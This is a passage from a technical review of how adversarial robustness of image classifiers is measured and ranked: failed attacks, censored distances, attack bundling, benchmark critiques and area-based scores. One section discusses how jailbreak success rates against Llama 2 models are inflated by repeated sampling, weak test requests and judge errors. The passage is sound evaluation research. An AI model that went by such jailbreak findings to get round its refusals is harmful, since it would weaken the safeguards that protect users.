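The missing inputs can include fragile ones, because a defence that flattens the gradients around an input can make an attack fail even where the boundary is close. If the attack missed Q's most fragile input instead, Q's mean would rise from 0.72 to 0.85. A mean over a weak attack's successes can therefore be too high or too low, even though the attack can only overstate the distortion of an individual input.

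Papers on attacks often report the mean distortion over successful attacks as a secondary figure. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) gives this mean for each attack, counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it. Each attack's mean therefore covers its own set of images, so the means are hard to compare when success rates differ. The paper also gives robust accuracy at five budgets for each model and norm, and this calculation includes the images on which the attack failed.

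Some software reports a robustness score that has this problem. The "empirical robustness" defined by Holistic AI divides the size of each change by the size of the original image, then averages over successful attacks. According to the documentation, a higher score means greater robustness, but a score of 0 means the attack changed no predictions. So a classifier that the attack fools on one image in a hundred, with a 5% change, scores 0.05, and its score would fall to 0 if the attack failed on every image.

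### Keeping the failures in the figure

There are several ways to include failures. The table applies four of them to P and Q, again assuming that the attack fails on P's input at 3.0 and finds the exact distance for every other input.

| Treatment of the failure | P | Q | Appears stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out and take the mean | 0.5 | 0.72 | Q |
| Count it as infinite and take the median | 0.5 | 0.8 | Q |
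| Count it as 5 and take the mean | 1.4 | 0.72 | P |
| Report the success rate at a budget of 0.6 | 80% | 20% | Q |
| Report the success rate at a budget of 1.0 | 80% | 100% | P |

The medians and the two success rates are the same as they would be with complete data, but both means are wrong for P, whose true mean is 1.0.

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) records an infinite distance for each failed attack and reports the median distance. Every recorded distance is then at least as large as the true minimum, so the reported median is an upper bound on the true median, regardless of which inputs the attack failed on. For f2, this method would give a finite median in the best case and infinite medians in the average and worst cases, so the order of the cases would no longer be reversed.

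An infinite median is hard to compare, but it correctly shows that the attack failed on most inputs. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) warns that the median can be infinite and reports accuracy at a fixed budget beside each median. Brendel and colleagues had the same problem with two older attacks, SparseFool and SaliencyMap, which sometimes found too few adversarial examples to produce a score.

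Another option is to give failures a large finite value. The *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), a competition between attacks and defences, used a conservative upper bound for each failure and then took the median. The exact value hardly affects the median as long as the attack succeeds on most inputs, but it can change the mean a lot. For example, counting P's failure as 10 instead of 5 would raise the mean from 1.4 to 2.4.

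One defensible value is the distance to the nearest known image that the classifier labels differently. This distance is an upper bound on the minimal distortion, and finding it doesn't require an attack. On MNIST, Carlini and colleagues report that the median L2 distance between a digit and the most similar image of another class is less than 9, far below the theoretical maximum of 28.

#### Treating failures as censored

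When a patient is still alive at the end of a study, medical researchers know only that the patient's survival time is longer than the follow-up, and they call the observation censored. An evaluation could likewise record an unsuccessful attack with a largest budget of 2 as "more than 2".

The standard method for such data is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each distance where an attack succeeds, the estimator multiplies the survival curve by the share of inputs still under test that survive. For example, an evaluator might raise the budget step by step on five inputs. Attacks succeed on three of them, at distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2, and the evaluator runs out of time on the other two after reaching budgets of 0.6 and 2.0.

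- At 0.5, one of five inputs falls, which leaves robust accuracy at 80%.
- At 0.8, one of the three inputs still under test falls, which leaves 80% × 2/3 = 53%.
- At 1.2, one of the remaining two falls, which leaves 27%.

Counting the input abandoned at 0.6 as robust at every budget would give 60% at 0.8 and 40% at 1.2. Leaving it out would give 50% and 25%. If the evaluator had tested every input up to the same budget, the method would reproduce the robustness curve up to that budget, so it helps only when the limits differ between inputs.

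The analogy with patients has two weaknesses. The estimator assumes that the reason for stopping is unrelated to the distance, but searches probably run out of time more often on hard inputs. A failed attack also doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget, whereas a patient who is still alive has certainly survived. Verifiers fit the method better, because a certified radius is a true lower bound even if the verifier times out afterward.

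Survival analysis can also extrapolate beyond the last observation by assuming a shape for the distribution. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies such models, including a log-normal one, to language models under adversarial attack, with time in place of distortion.

Suppose that minimal distortions are log-normal with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8 in the logarithm, and that an attack with a largest budget of 1.96 breaks 80% of inputs. The true mean is 1.38. The mean over successes is 0.89, below even the median, and counting failures as 1.96 gives 1.10. Extrapolating from a log-normal model fitted to the same data could recover the 1.38, but only by assuming the shape of the tail beyond the attack's budget. That assumption is risky for defended networks, since Bosman and colleagues found that most distributions after adversarial training weren't log-normal.

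#### Plotting success against budget

A plot of success rate against budget doesn't require inventing a distance for inputs on which the attack failed, or assuming anything about the tail. *RobFR* (2020), a benchmark for face recognition, describes how to draw it from a minimum-norm attack by finding the smallest change for each input and then counting how many of these are below each budget. Failed inputs stay in the denominator but never count as successes, so the curve levels off at the attack's overall success rate.

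Attacks that work at a fixed budget can produce the same plot, but they need more computation. Carlini and colleagues suggest using binary search to find the smallest successful budget for each input, rather than rerunning the attack on every input at every budget. Scionis and colleagues (2026) argue that the curve should be the main tool for evaluating robustness. The curve is still an estimate, because a failed attack counts as robustness even when it failed because the attack was weak.

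### What a success rate cannot show

A low success rate can result from a strong defence or a weak attack, and the rate alone doesn't show which. The low success rates against defensive distillation, for example, came from weak attacks.

Carlini and colleagues point out that any attack should eventually reach 100% success if it may change the input without limit, if only by replacing it with a real example of another class. If it doesn't, the evaluator is applying the attack incorrectly. This doesn't hold for a classifier that gives every possible input the same label, because no change can fool it. The penalty f2 fails the 100% check, reaching only 80% even in the best case.

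An attack can succeed every time and still produce more distortion than necessary. The cross-entropy penalty also reached 100% in all three cases, but its worst-case mean was 7.76, compared with 6.03 for f6. An attack that replaced images with photographs of other classes would reach 100% too. Since every working attack scores 100% without a distortion budget, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distortion for such attacks instead of the success rate. They also accept a success rate that counts any distortion above a threshold as a failure, if the paper states the threshold.

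Other checks apply when there is a budget. The success rate should never fall as the budget grows, and a many-step attack should beat a single-step one. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey square. Whatever the defence, a classifier for ten equally common classes gives that square one label, which is right for at most 10% of the images. A reported robust accuracy of 30% at that budget therefore means the attack missed adversarial examples.

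A success rate at one budget also doesn't show how close the failed attacks came to succeeding. P's success rate is zero at a budget of 0.49 and 80% at 0.5. Nor does it show how far below the budget the successful attacks were. Q's success rate at a budget of 1.0 would still be 100% if all five of its distances were 0.01.

The same problem affects comparisons between attacks. In *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) plotted success against L2 distortion for two iterative attacks on CIFAR-10, the Basic Iterative Method and a variant with momentum. The curves cross near 100% success, with the momentum variant doing better at smaller distortions and the basic method at larger ones. Two researchers who each test only one distortion can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Wu and colleagues recommend comparing attacks over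 a stated range, using each attack's best settings in each part of the range.

### Success rates when nobody measures distortion

Evaluations of language models often report success rates with no distortion figure. Testers take requests the model should refuse, apply a jailbreak that alters the requests or the model's settings, and count how often the model complies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons between such rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They argue that a comparison is meaningful only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately.

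Giving one attack more attempts than another breaks the first condition. In an earlier study by Huang and colleagues, a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for another called GCG. But the testers generated one response per request for GCG and 392 for Generation Exploitation, drawing eight samples at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. Even if each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

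They then reran the experiment with 49 samples at every setting. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's responses are). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. This can happen because success can be distributed differently across requests and still have the same average. If half of the requests succeed 40% of the time and the rest never do, the single-attempt rate is 20% and the 49-attempt rate is about 50%. If every request succeeds 20% of the time, the single-attempt rate is still 20%, but the 49-attempt rate is almost 100%.

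In a separate test on a smaller Llama 2 model, repeating the unaltered requests 50 times produced a success rate of 83%. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% with about 50 attempts. Different automated judges scored the two results, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but most of the jailbreak's apparent power could come from the repetition. The number of attempts acts much like a distortion budget here, so a success rate is hard to interpret without it.

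The choice of requests can undermine the second condition. In the study of 17 jailbreaks, models complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 supposedly harmful requests before any alteration. The requests they complied with correspond to images that a classifier mislabels without any change. But Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the 160 requests weren't harmful. Of ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

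Judges also make mistakes, which is less of a problem for image classifiers because the test set supplies the correct label. If a model's true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. Working backwards, the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. Equal overall accuracy therefore isn't enough to make the rates comparable. If evaluators publish both error rates for each model, readers can correct the figures by computing (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which gives 50% for both.

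## Why the strongest attack must be chosen separately for each input

An attack can only give an upper bound on an input's minimal distortion, so evaluators usually run several and combine the results. The order in which they combine them matters. Suppose two attacks search for adversarial examples near four images that a network classifies correctly.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean | Robust accuracy at 0.9 |
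|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 50% |
| Attack 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 75% |
| Smaller of the two | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 25% |

Averaging each attack's distances and taking the lower mean gives 1.0, while taking the smaller distance for each image and then averaging gives 0.7. The second method can never give a larger result, because the smaller distance for an image is at most what either attack found. Both results are upper bounds on the true mean, so the lower one is the better estimate. The two results are equal only if one attack does at least as well as the other on every image.

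Averaging before taking the minimum, which is the wrong order, can also reverse the ranking of two defences. Suppose both attacks find a distance of 0.9 on every image for a second defence. The first defence ranks higher when we compare the lowest mean from either attack (1.0 against 0.9), but the second ranks higher when we take the smaller distance for each image and then average (0.9 against 0.7).

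With targeted attacks, the minimum over attacks has to come before the maximum over wrong labels. If one attack reaches two labels at distances of 1 and 3, and another at 3 and 1, an attacker can reach either label at a distance of 1, so the worst case is 1. Computing each attack's worst case first would give 3.

### Attack bundling

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, uses the name "attack bundling" for the correct order, which is to choose the strongest attack for each input before averaging over inputs. He added it to CleverHans, a software library of attacks. He focused mainly on error rates at a fixed budget. Papers commonly listed a defence's error rate under each attack and compared defences by the highest of these rates.

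Suppose ten attacks each break 10 of 100 images, and no two break the same image. The highest error rate of any single attack is 10%, but an attacker who tries all ten on each image always succeeds, so the combined rate is 100%. If n attacks each break a different one of n images, the highest single-attack rate is 1/n, so it underestimates the combined rate by an amount that approaches 100 percentage points as n grows.

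That is the extreme case, and real attacks probably overlap much more, since some images are harder to attack than others. Separate error rates don't show the overlap, but the combined rate must be at least the highest of them and at most their sum. Rates of 3%, 11% and 20% mean a combined rate between 20% and 34%. In Goodfellow's MNIST test, a bundle of a 40-step attack, a 1,000-step attack and random noise was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone. Adding several random starts for each attack helped further. Restarting one attack from n random points also bundles n attacks.

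Bundling assumes that the attacker can try many changes and see which works. An attacker with a copy of the network can do this in private, even if the service that runs the network bans accounts that probe it. The assumption is less safe in other settings:

- An attacker who can't observe the network's outputs doesn't know which change worked. Goodfellow suggests choosing the one that fools the most substitute networks.
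- A randomised defence may respond differently the second time. The attacker can then choose the change that works best on average over repeated trials.
- An attacker who sees the input only shortly before acting may not have time for many attacks.

### The critique of DeepSec

Averaging error rates over attacks understates the danger even more than reporting the highest rate from a single attack. In one of Goodfellow's examples, three attacks produce error rates of 3%, 11% and 99%. The mean is about 38%, but an attacker would use the third attack and cause a 99% error rate.

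In *DEEPSEC*, Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) present the DeepSec software platform as a benchmark. It has 16 attacks, half of them targeted, and 13 defences. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) objects that DeepSec scores defences by their average performance against the attacks. On CIFAR-10, the defence NAT had the highest average. But earlier work that attacked NAT directly had found it less accurate, under every distance measure, than the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues.

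DeepSec also averaged over threat models, the kinds of change an attacker may make. By Carlini's account, a score of 60% means that an attacker who picks L∞ 50% of the time, L2 45% and L0 5%, then picks a random attack for that norm, would fail 60% of the time. No real attacker would behave like this. The score also hides large differences between defences. One that withstands every L0 and L2 attack but only 20% of L∞ attacks scores 60%, as does one that withstands 60% of attacks in each norm.

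Choosing the strongest of the 16 attacks for each input would not have fixed DeepSec's results, because DeepSec generated its adversarial examples on an undefended network and then tested them on the defended ones. This measures only whether examples transfer from one network to another. Carlini grants that transfer may be of some interest, but DeepSec claimed to test attackers with full access to each defence.

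He also found faults in the attacks themselves. DeepSec reported a 30.4% success rate for the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, but his own implementation reached 66% on the same model. When he ran DeepSec's version 16 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, enough to make many of the reported differences between attacks meaningless.

Another comparison, in DeepSec, used different denominators for the LLC attack and its stronger iterative version, ILLC. DeepSec tested the defended network only on the examples that had fooled the undefended one, which were 134 of 1,000 for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC. LLC had the higher reported success rate, 39% against 16.3%, but it fooled the defended network on only about 52 images, compared with about 163 for ILLC.

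### Averaging over kinds of change

The objection to averaging is strongest when all the attacks search the same set of permitted changes, because the attacker can then use whichever works. A defender who doesn't know what kinds of change future attackers will make has a better reason to average. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, point out that the expected error is a reasonable measure if the defender knows how often attackers will use each kind. Without that knowledge, averaging at least gives a better score to a defence that works against many kinds of change.

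They tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of change, each at 20 strengths. These include the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, colour shifts, spatial distortions and changes to an image's JPEG encoding. For each of the 180 combinations, they divided the model's accuracy by that of a reference network trained against that exact change:

competitiveness ratio = 100 × model's accuracy / reference network's accuracy

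A model with 30% accuracy where the reference network has 60% gets a ratio of 50. The average score is the mean of these ratios, and the worst score is the lowest. (Both also include the ratio on unaltered images.)

Among the 16 models, the highest average score was 67.76 and the highest worst-case score was 3.30. The models also rank differently on the two scores. The three models with the highest worst-case scores came fourth, fifth and sixth by average. The MultiRobustBench website has a separate leaderboard for each score.

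A change in training can also raise a network's average score while lowering its worst score. This happened when Dai and colleagues added synthetic images to the training data of a network trained against L2 changes.

The ranking by worst score deserves less weight than the gap between the scores. The three highest worst scores are 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47, so every model fails almost completely against at least one change. These scores are not accuracies, although Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe the 3.30 as 3.30% robustness. Since the reference network's accuracy can't exceed 100%, the top model's worst accuracy is at most 3.3%. That still supports the claim in *MultiRobustBench* that every model does worse than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time.

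The worst score is the lowest ratio on any one combination, the shortcut Goodfellow criticises, rather than the result of choosing the strongest change separately for each image. An attacker who could choose freely among the 180 combinations for each image might leave even fewer images correctly classified. Dai and colleagues avoid reporting accuracy under that attack because one inherently difficult kind of change could dominate the result. This is a fair reason when the aim is to measure progress, but an attacker would not avoid a change because it is inherently difficult to defend against.

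The benchmark does, however, combine attacks within one kind of change. For changes measured by LPIPS, a distance designed to match human perception, an image counts as robust only if two different attacks both fail on it. It seems right for evaluators to take the minimum over attacks that search the same set of changes, and to consider averaging only over different kinds of change.

The average depends on which kinds of attack the evaluator lists and how much weight each gets. For example, two of the nine kinds in MultiRobustBench alter JPEG encodings, so JPEG changes count twice as much as colour shifts. Dai, Xiang and colleagues argue that nobody can anticipate every future kind of attack, and that developers should also design defences they can update quickly after deployment.

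### How current evaluations combine attacks

AutoAttack runs four attacks at one budget and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient while staying within the budget, with different loss functions. The third is the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, and the fourth, Square, is a black-box attack, which uses only the network's outputs. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) uses AutoAttack for its leaderboard of defences, but is also open to results from attacks adapted to a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness.

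Cinà and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compare attacks by the distances they find rather than by their success at one budget. The project's website, AttackBench, describes tests of 20 attacks in 102 implementations. For each image, the benchmark keeps the smallest distance that any attack found, and these distances give the lowest known robustness curve. An attack's optimality index measures how close its own curve comes to that one:

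index = (A·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A·ε₀ − area under the lowest known curve)

Here A is the network's accuracy without an attack, ε₀ is the budget at which the lowest known curve reaches zero, and both areas are measured from 0 to ε₀. The product A·ε₀ is the area under the curve if every attack failed. The index is therefore the share of the achievable reduction in area that one attack produces on its own.

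In the example with four images, A is 1 and ε₀ is 1.0. The area under the lowest known curve is 0.7, and the areas under the two attacks' curves up to ε₀ are 0.8 and 0.9.

- Attack 1 has an index of (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.7) = 67%.
- Attack 2 has an index of (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.7) = 33%.

Attack 1 is stronger by this index, although its mean distance is higher (1.2 against 1.0). The index counts every distance above ε₀ as ε₀, so Attack 1's large distances on images 2 and 4 count against it less than they do in the mean. A failed attack also counts as ε₀, so there is no need to choose an arbitrary distance for it.

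AttackBench averages the index over several networks to rank individual attacks. Scionis and colleagues use the same average to build combinations of attacks. They start with no attacks and repeatedly make the addition that raises the average most per extra query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. An addition can be a new attack, a random restart, a run aimed at a particular wrong label, or more queries for an attack already in the combination. They stop at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 queries because they quickly find closer examples on some images and then improve little.

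They built these combinations on 17 defences and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each defence and norm. The table compares the 12,000-query version with AutoAttack. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The reference budgets are standard, such as 8/255 for L∞ on CIFAR-10.

| Norm | Defences where its index at least matches AutoAttack's | Defences where it at least matches AutoAttack at the reference budget | Mean robust accuracy at the reference budget, relative to AutoAttack |
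|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The new combination's clearest gain is for L2, where it lowered one ImageNet defence's robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. For L∞ at the reference budget, AutoAttack kept a slight lead, with a largest margin of 0.9 points. Of the five defences counted in the new combination's favour, it ties with AutoAttack on four and leads by 0.2 points on the fifth.

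The L∞ result for the whole curve is less secure. AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets for each network and joined the results with straight lines. Wherever the true curve is convex, the lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. The average difference in the index for L∞ is only about a third of a percentage point, so this error could matter.

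AutoAttack used between 192 and 7,006 queries on the 13 test defences, always fewer than the 12,000-query version. For L2, however, the 4,000-query version matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 at the reference budget. For L0, no AutoAttack comparison is available, but the 12,000-query version had an index of at least 98.1% on every test defence.

### Rejecting a defence early

Adding attacks or queries can lower a measured robustness curve but never raise it, because a new distance replaces an old one only if it is smaller. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation when comparing a new defence with an established one. The evaluator first attacks the new defence with the 4,000-query combination. If its curve is already below the established defence's 12,000-query curve, for the same images and norm, the evaluator can reject the new defence after a third of the queries. If the curves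 are close or cross, the evaluator can continue the same run to 8,000 or 12,000 queries.

The example uses two CIFAR-10 defences, labelled C6 and C9. C6 was trained against L∞ changes, and C9 was trained against L1, L2 and L∞ changes together. Under L∞, C9's robust accuracy curve after 4,000 queries lies entirely below C6's after 12,000. At a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy is 36.0% for C9 and 66.7% for C6.

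The rejection applies only to that norm. At an L1 budget of 12, C9 keeps 40.3% robust accuracy and C6 only 7.8%, so someone worried about L1 changes would choose C9 instead.

Scionis and colleagues conclude that C9 is less robust than C6 at every L∞ budget, but the rule doesn't quite prove this, because both curves are upper bounds and a stronger attack could in principle lower C6's curve below C9's. Proof would require a certified curve for C6 that lies above C9's measured one. A large change to C6's curve seems unlikely, since AutoAttack gives almost the same accuracy at 8/255 (66.5%).

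A high curve doesn't prove that a defence is robust. The attacks that Scionis and colleagues combine are all white-box (they have full access to the network) and all follow its gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that this gives unreliable results for defences that hide their gradients or contain steps without usable gradients. If every attack fails to make progress against such a defence, an attack can have an index of 100% and still miss much closer adversarial examples, because "optimal" means only the best result in the pool. They suggest adding black-box attacks, which their method could include because it needs only a distance for each image.

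High robustness figures can be misleading, as they were for the defence Sabre. Its developers claimed it was three times as robust as the previous best defence, with attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeding 11% of the time instead of 29%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traces the result to a bug in the evaluation code that masked the gradients. Correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%. Sabre's developers then added a new component that had its own bug, and changing one more line brought robust accuracy below the baseline.

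## Ranking defences by one budget, by area or by the whole curve

An evaluator with robustness curves for twenty defences can build a leaderboard that compares the curves at one agreed budget, compares the areas under them, or prints the curves without ranking the defences.

### One agreed budget

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks defences by robust accuracy at a fixed budget. Its maintainers started with the L∞ and L2 norms because researchers study these most. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, describes its four tracks:

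| Data set and norm | Budget | Defences | Mean accuracy, no attack | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by about 3% of its range.

In Bunzel's data, the leading CIFAR-10 network under L∞ is MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues, with 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published a month earlier, ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. The two papers may have used different copies of the leaderboard, or different columns. RobustBench lists both AutoAttack's result and the best known robust accuracy, which is lower if another attack has succeeded on more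 images. Its documentation, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, describes the best known figure as the one of interest.

The main argument for a shared budget is that it makes results from different years and laboratories comparable. *RobustBench* presents this as the way to find out which training ideas work. The resulting score is also easy to interpret, since it is the share of images on which an attacker with that budget fails. Researchers don't have to invent a distance for images where the attack fails, and one extremely robust image counts no more than any other.

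The margins can be small, though. Carlini, in *Initial Query*, reproduces an older copy of the leaderboard in which the top two CIFAR-10 defences score 71.07% and 70.69%. They differ by 38 images in a test set of 10,000, so a slightly different budget might have reversed their order.

### Curves that cross

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove that the order at some budgets guarantees nothing about the order at others. Take any two finite sets of budgets with no budget in common. It is always possible to construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second. (The paper's main text makes the claim for any two disjoint sets, but the proof covers finite ones. The claim fails for some infinite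 sets, such as the rational and the irrational budgets, because the curves can't swap places that finely.)

The construction places separate inputs near each classifier's boundary. Suppose we want F to rank above G at budgets of 1 and 3, and below G at 2 and 4. All inputs lie on a line, with F's boundary at −10 and G's at 10. Each classifier outputs class 0 to the left of its boundary and class 1 to the right.

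- Four class 0 inputs lie to the left of −10, two of them 1.5 from F's boundary and two 3.5 from it.
- Three class 1 inputs lie to the right of 10, one of them 0.5 from G's boundary and two 2.5 from it.

Both classifiers label all seven inputs correctly. Every class 0 input is more than 20 from G's boundary, and every class 1 input is more than 20 from F's. At small budgets, each group therefore affects only one classifier's curve.

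| Budget | Inputs F still gets right | Inputs G still gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **7** | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | **6** |
| 3 | **5** | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | **4** |

Continuing the pattern with more inputs gives as many reversals as anyone wants.

The theorem doesn't show how often trained networks behave like this, so Risse and colleagues also measured the curves of published CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives robust accuracy under L∞ for an undefended network and four defended ones. Margin training pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

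| Budget | Undefended | Adversarial training | Provable training | Margin and adversarial training | Margin training for L1 and L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | **62%** | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | **43%** | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | **27%** | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training goes from first of the four defences to third and then to last. The drop from third to last rests on a gap of one percentage point, which a better attack could reverse, but the fall from first place is much larger. The networks have only two convolutional layers, so the results may not carry over to the leaderboard's networks.

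Accuracy at a few budgets can still be enough to rank two defences over a whole range if the gap between them is large enough. Provable training keeps 27% accuracy at 8/255, while margin training for L1 and L∞ has 26% at 4/255. Accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so provable training leads at every budget from 4/255 to 8/255.

The undefended network's curve crosses nearly all the others, because it usually has higher accuracy at a budget of zero but loses that lead well before the reference budget. Bunzel matched 184 RobustBench defences with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture, and only two defences had higher accuracy on unaltered images, each by about 0.4 percentage points. RobustBench reports accuracy both without an attack and at the reference budget, so its readers see two points on each curve.

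Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack at ten budgets to look for crossings among 30 larger defences. On CIFAR-10 under L2, 17 of 20 defences moved at least five ranks as the budget varied. On ImageNet under L∞, all 10 moved at least two.

Ranks can exaggerate these changes, because many defences have similar scores. At an L2 budget of 0.5, only 3.4 percentage points separate the 9th and 14th CIFAR-10 defences. With 1,000 test images, each of those scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so some of the changes in rank could be noise. The mix of defences probably matters too, because only four of the 20 were trained against L2 perturbations alone, and training against different norms may give the curves different shapes.

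### The area under the curve

Ranking by area avoids choosing a budget and still gives a single order. It also agrees with dominance whenever one curve dominates another.

Scionis and colleagues express the area as a percentage of the best result that a pool of defences achieves. For each input x, they take the largest distance that any defence in the pool reaches:

d\*(x) = the maximum of d(x; g) over all defences g in the pool

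Here d(x; g) is the smallest distance at which their attacks changed the label of x on defence g. The values of d\*(x) form the curve of an imaginary defence, the defence frontier, which is as robust on each input as the best real defence for that input. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a defence f is

DOI(f) = area under f's curve / area under the frontier's curve

Both areas run from zero to the budget at which the frontier's curve reaches zero. No defence in the pool has a larger distance than that on any input, so neither area leaves anything out. Since the area under a robustness curve is the mean distance,

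DOI(f) = mean of d(x; f) / mean of d\*(x)

The invented classifiers P and Q show how this works. Suppose their distances refer to the same five inputs in the same order.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Mean | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 83% |
| Q | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Frontier | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 100% |

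P ranks first because of its fifth input, as it does by the plain mean. Dividing by the frontier can't change the order because the divisor is the same for every defence. The index therefore gives easy inputs the same weight as the mean does.

A defence's score depends on which others are in the pool. Adding a third defence with a distance of 3 on every input would cut P's score to 33% and Q's to 24%, although neither classifier had changed. A classifier that always outputs the same label has infinite distances, so adding it would make the frontier's mean infinite and reduce every ordinary defence's score to zero.

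Scionis and colleagues published a fixed pool so that later scores stay comparable. A defence outside the pool could then score above 100%, and any distance beyond the frontier's end would be cut off.

#### Two defences that swap places

The table compares four CIFAR-10 defences under L2. Wang and colleagues (2023) trained the network labelled C19 against L∞ changes, and Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained C9 against L1, L2 and L∞ changes together. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained C11 against L2 changes, and Jiang and colleagues trained C8 against L1 changes.

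| Defence | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Rank of 20 | DOI | Rank of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| C19 | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5% | 8 |
| C8 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| C9 | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4% | 7 |

C19 leads C9 by 11.4 percentage points at the reference budget of 0.5 but has a slightly smaller area. According to Scionis and colleagues, the order of the two defences reverses only beyond 0.5, so C9 must make up the lost area there. The area beyond 0.5 is the share of images that survive at 0.5 times their average distance past it. For C9 to have the larger total area, its surviving images must lie at least 0.703 / 0.589 = 1.19 times as far past the budget, on average, as C19's.

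The two areas are too close to say that C9 is better overall, since its mean distance is only about 1.5% larger than C19's. If the standard deviation of the distances is half their mean, a sample of 1,000 images gives each mean a standard error of about 1.6%. The two defences are therefore nearly equal by area, while C19 is well ahead at the fixed budget.

C8 gives a clearer reversal. It is 8.1 percentage points behind C19 at the reference budget, yet its mean distance is 24% larger. C19 is the better choice against an attacker with a budget of 0.5, but C8 is probably better for someone who expects much larger changes.

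The two methods agree much better under L∞, the norm for which most of these defences were designed. On CIFAR-10, every defence's rank by DOI is within two places of its rank by robust accuracy at 8/255. However, C6 moves from third by robust accuracy to first by DOI. Its robust accuracy (66.7%) is lower than that of C4 (67.9%) and C19 (67.8%), but its DOI is higher (87.7%, against 83.8% and 83.7%), so its curve must cross both of theirs.

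Area is most useful when a single budget can't separate the defences. On ImageNet at 4/255, the defences labelled I3 and I9 have robust accuracies of 54.1% and 54.0%, a difference of one image in 1,000. Their DOI scores are 75.0% and 83.9%, so I9's mean distance is about 12% larger.

#### Adding the classifier's confidence

Guo, Gong and colleagues, in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, propose a related measure called adversarial hypervolume. At each budget, they look for the change that most reduces the network's confidence in the correct label. They then plot the remaining confidence against the budget and take the area, averaged over images. If p is the probability that the network gives the correct label and m is the number of classes, the confidence score is

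1 + ln p / ln m, or zero if this is negative

With ten classes, the score is 1 at p = 1, about 0.70 at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0.1.

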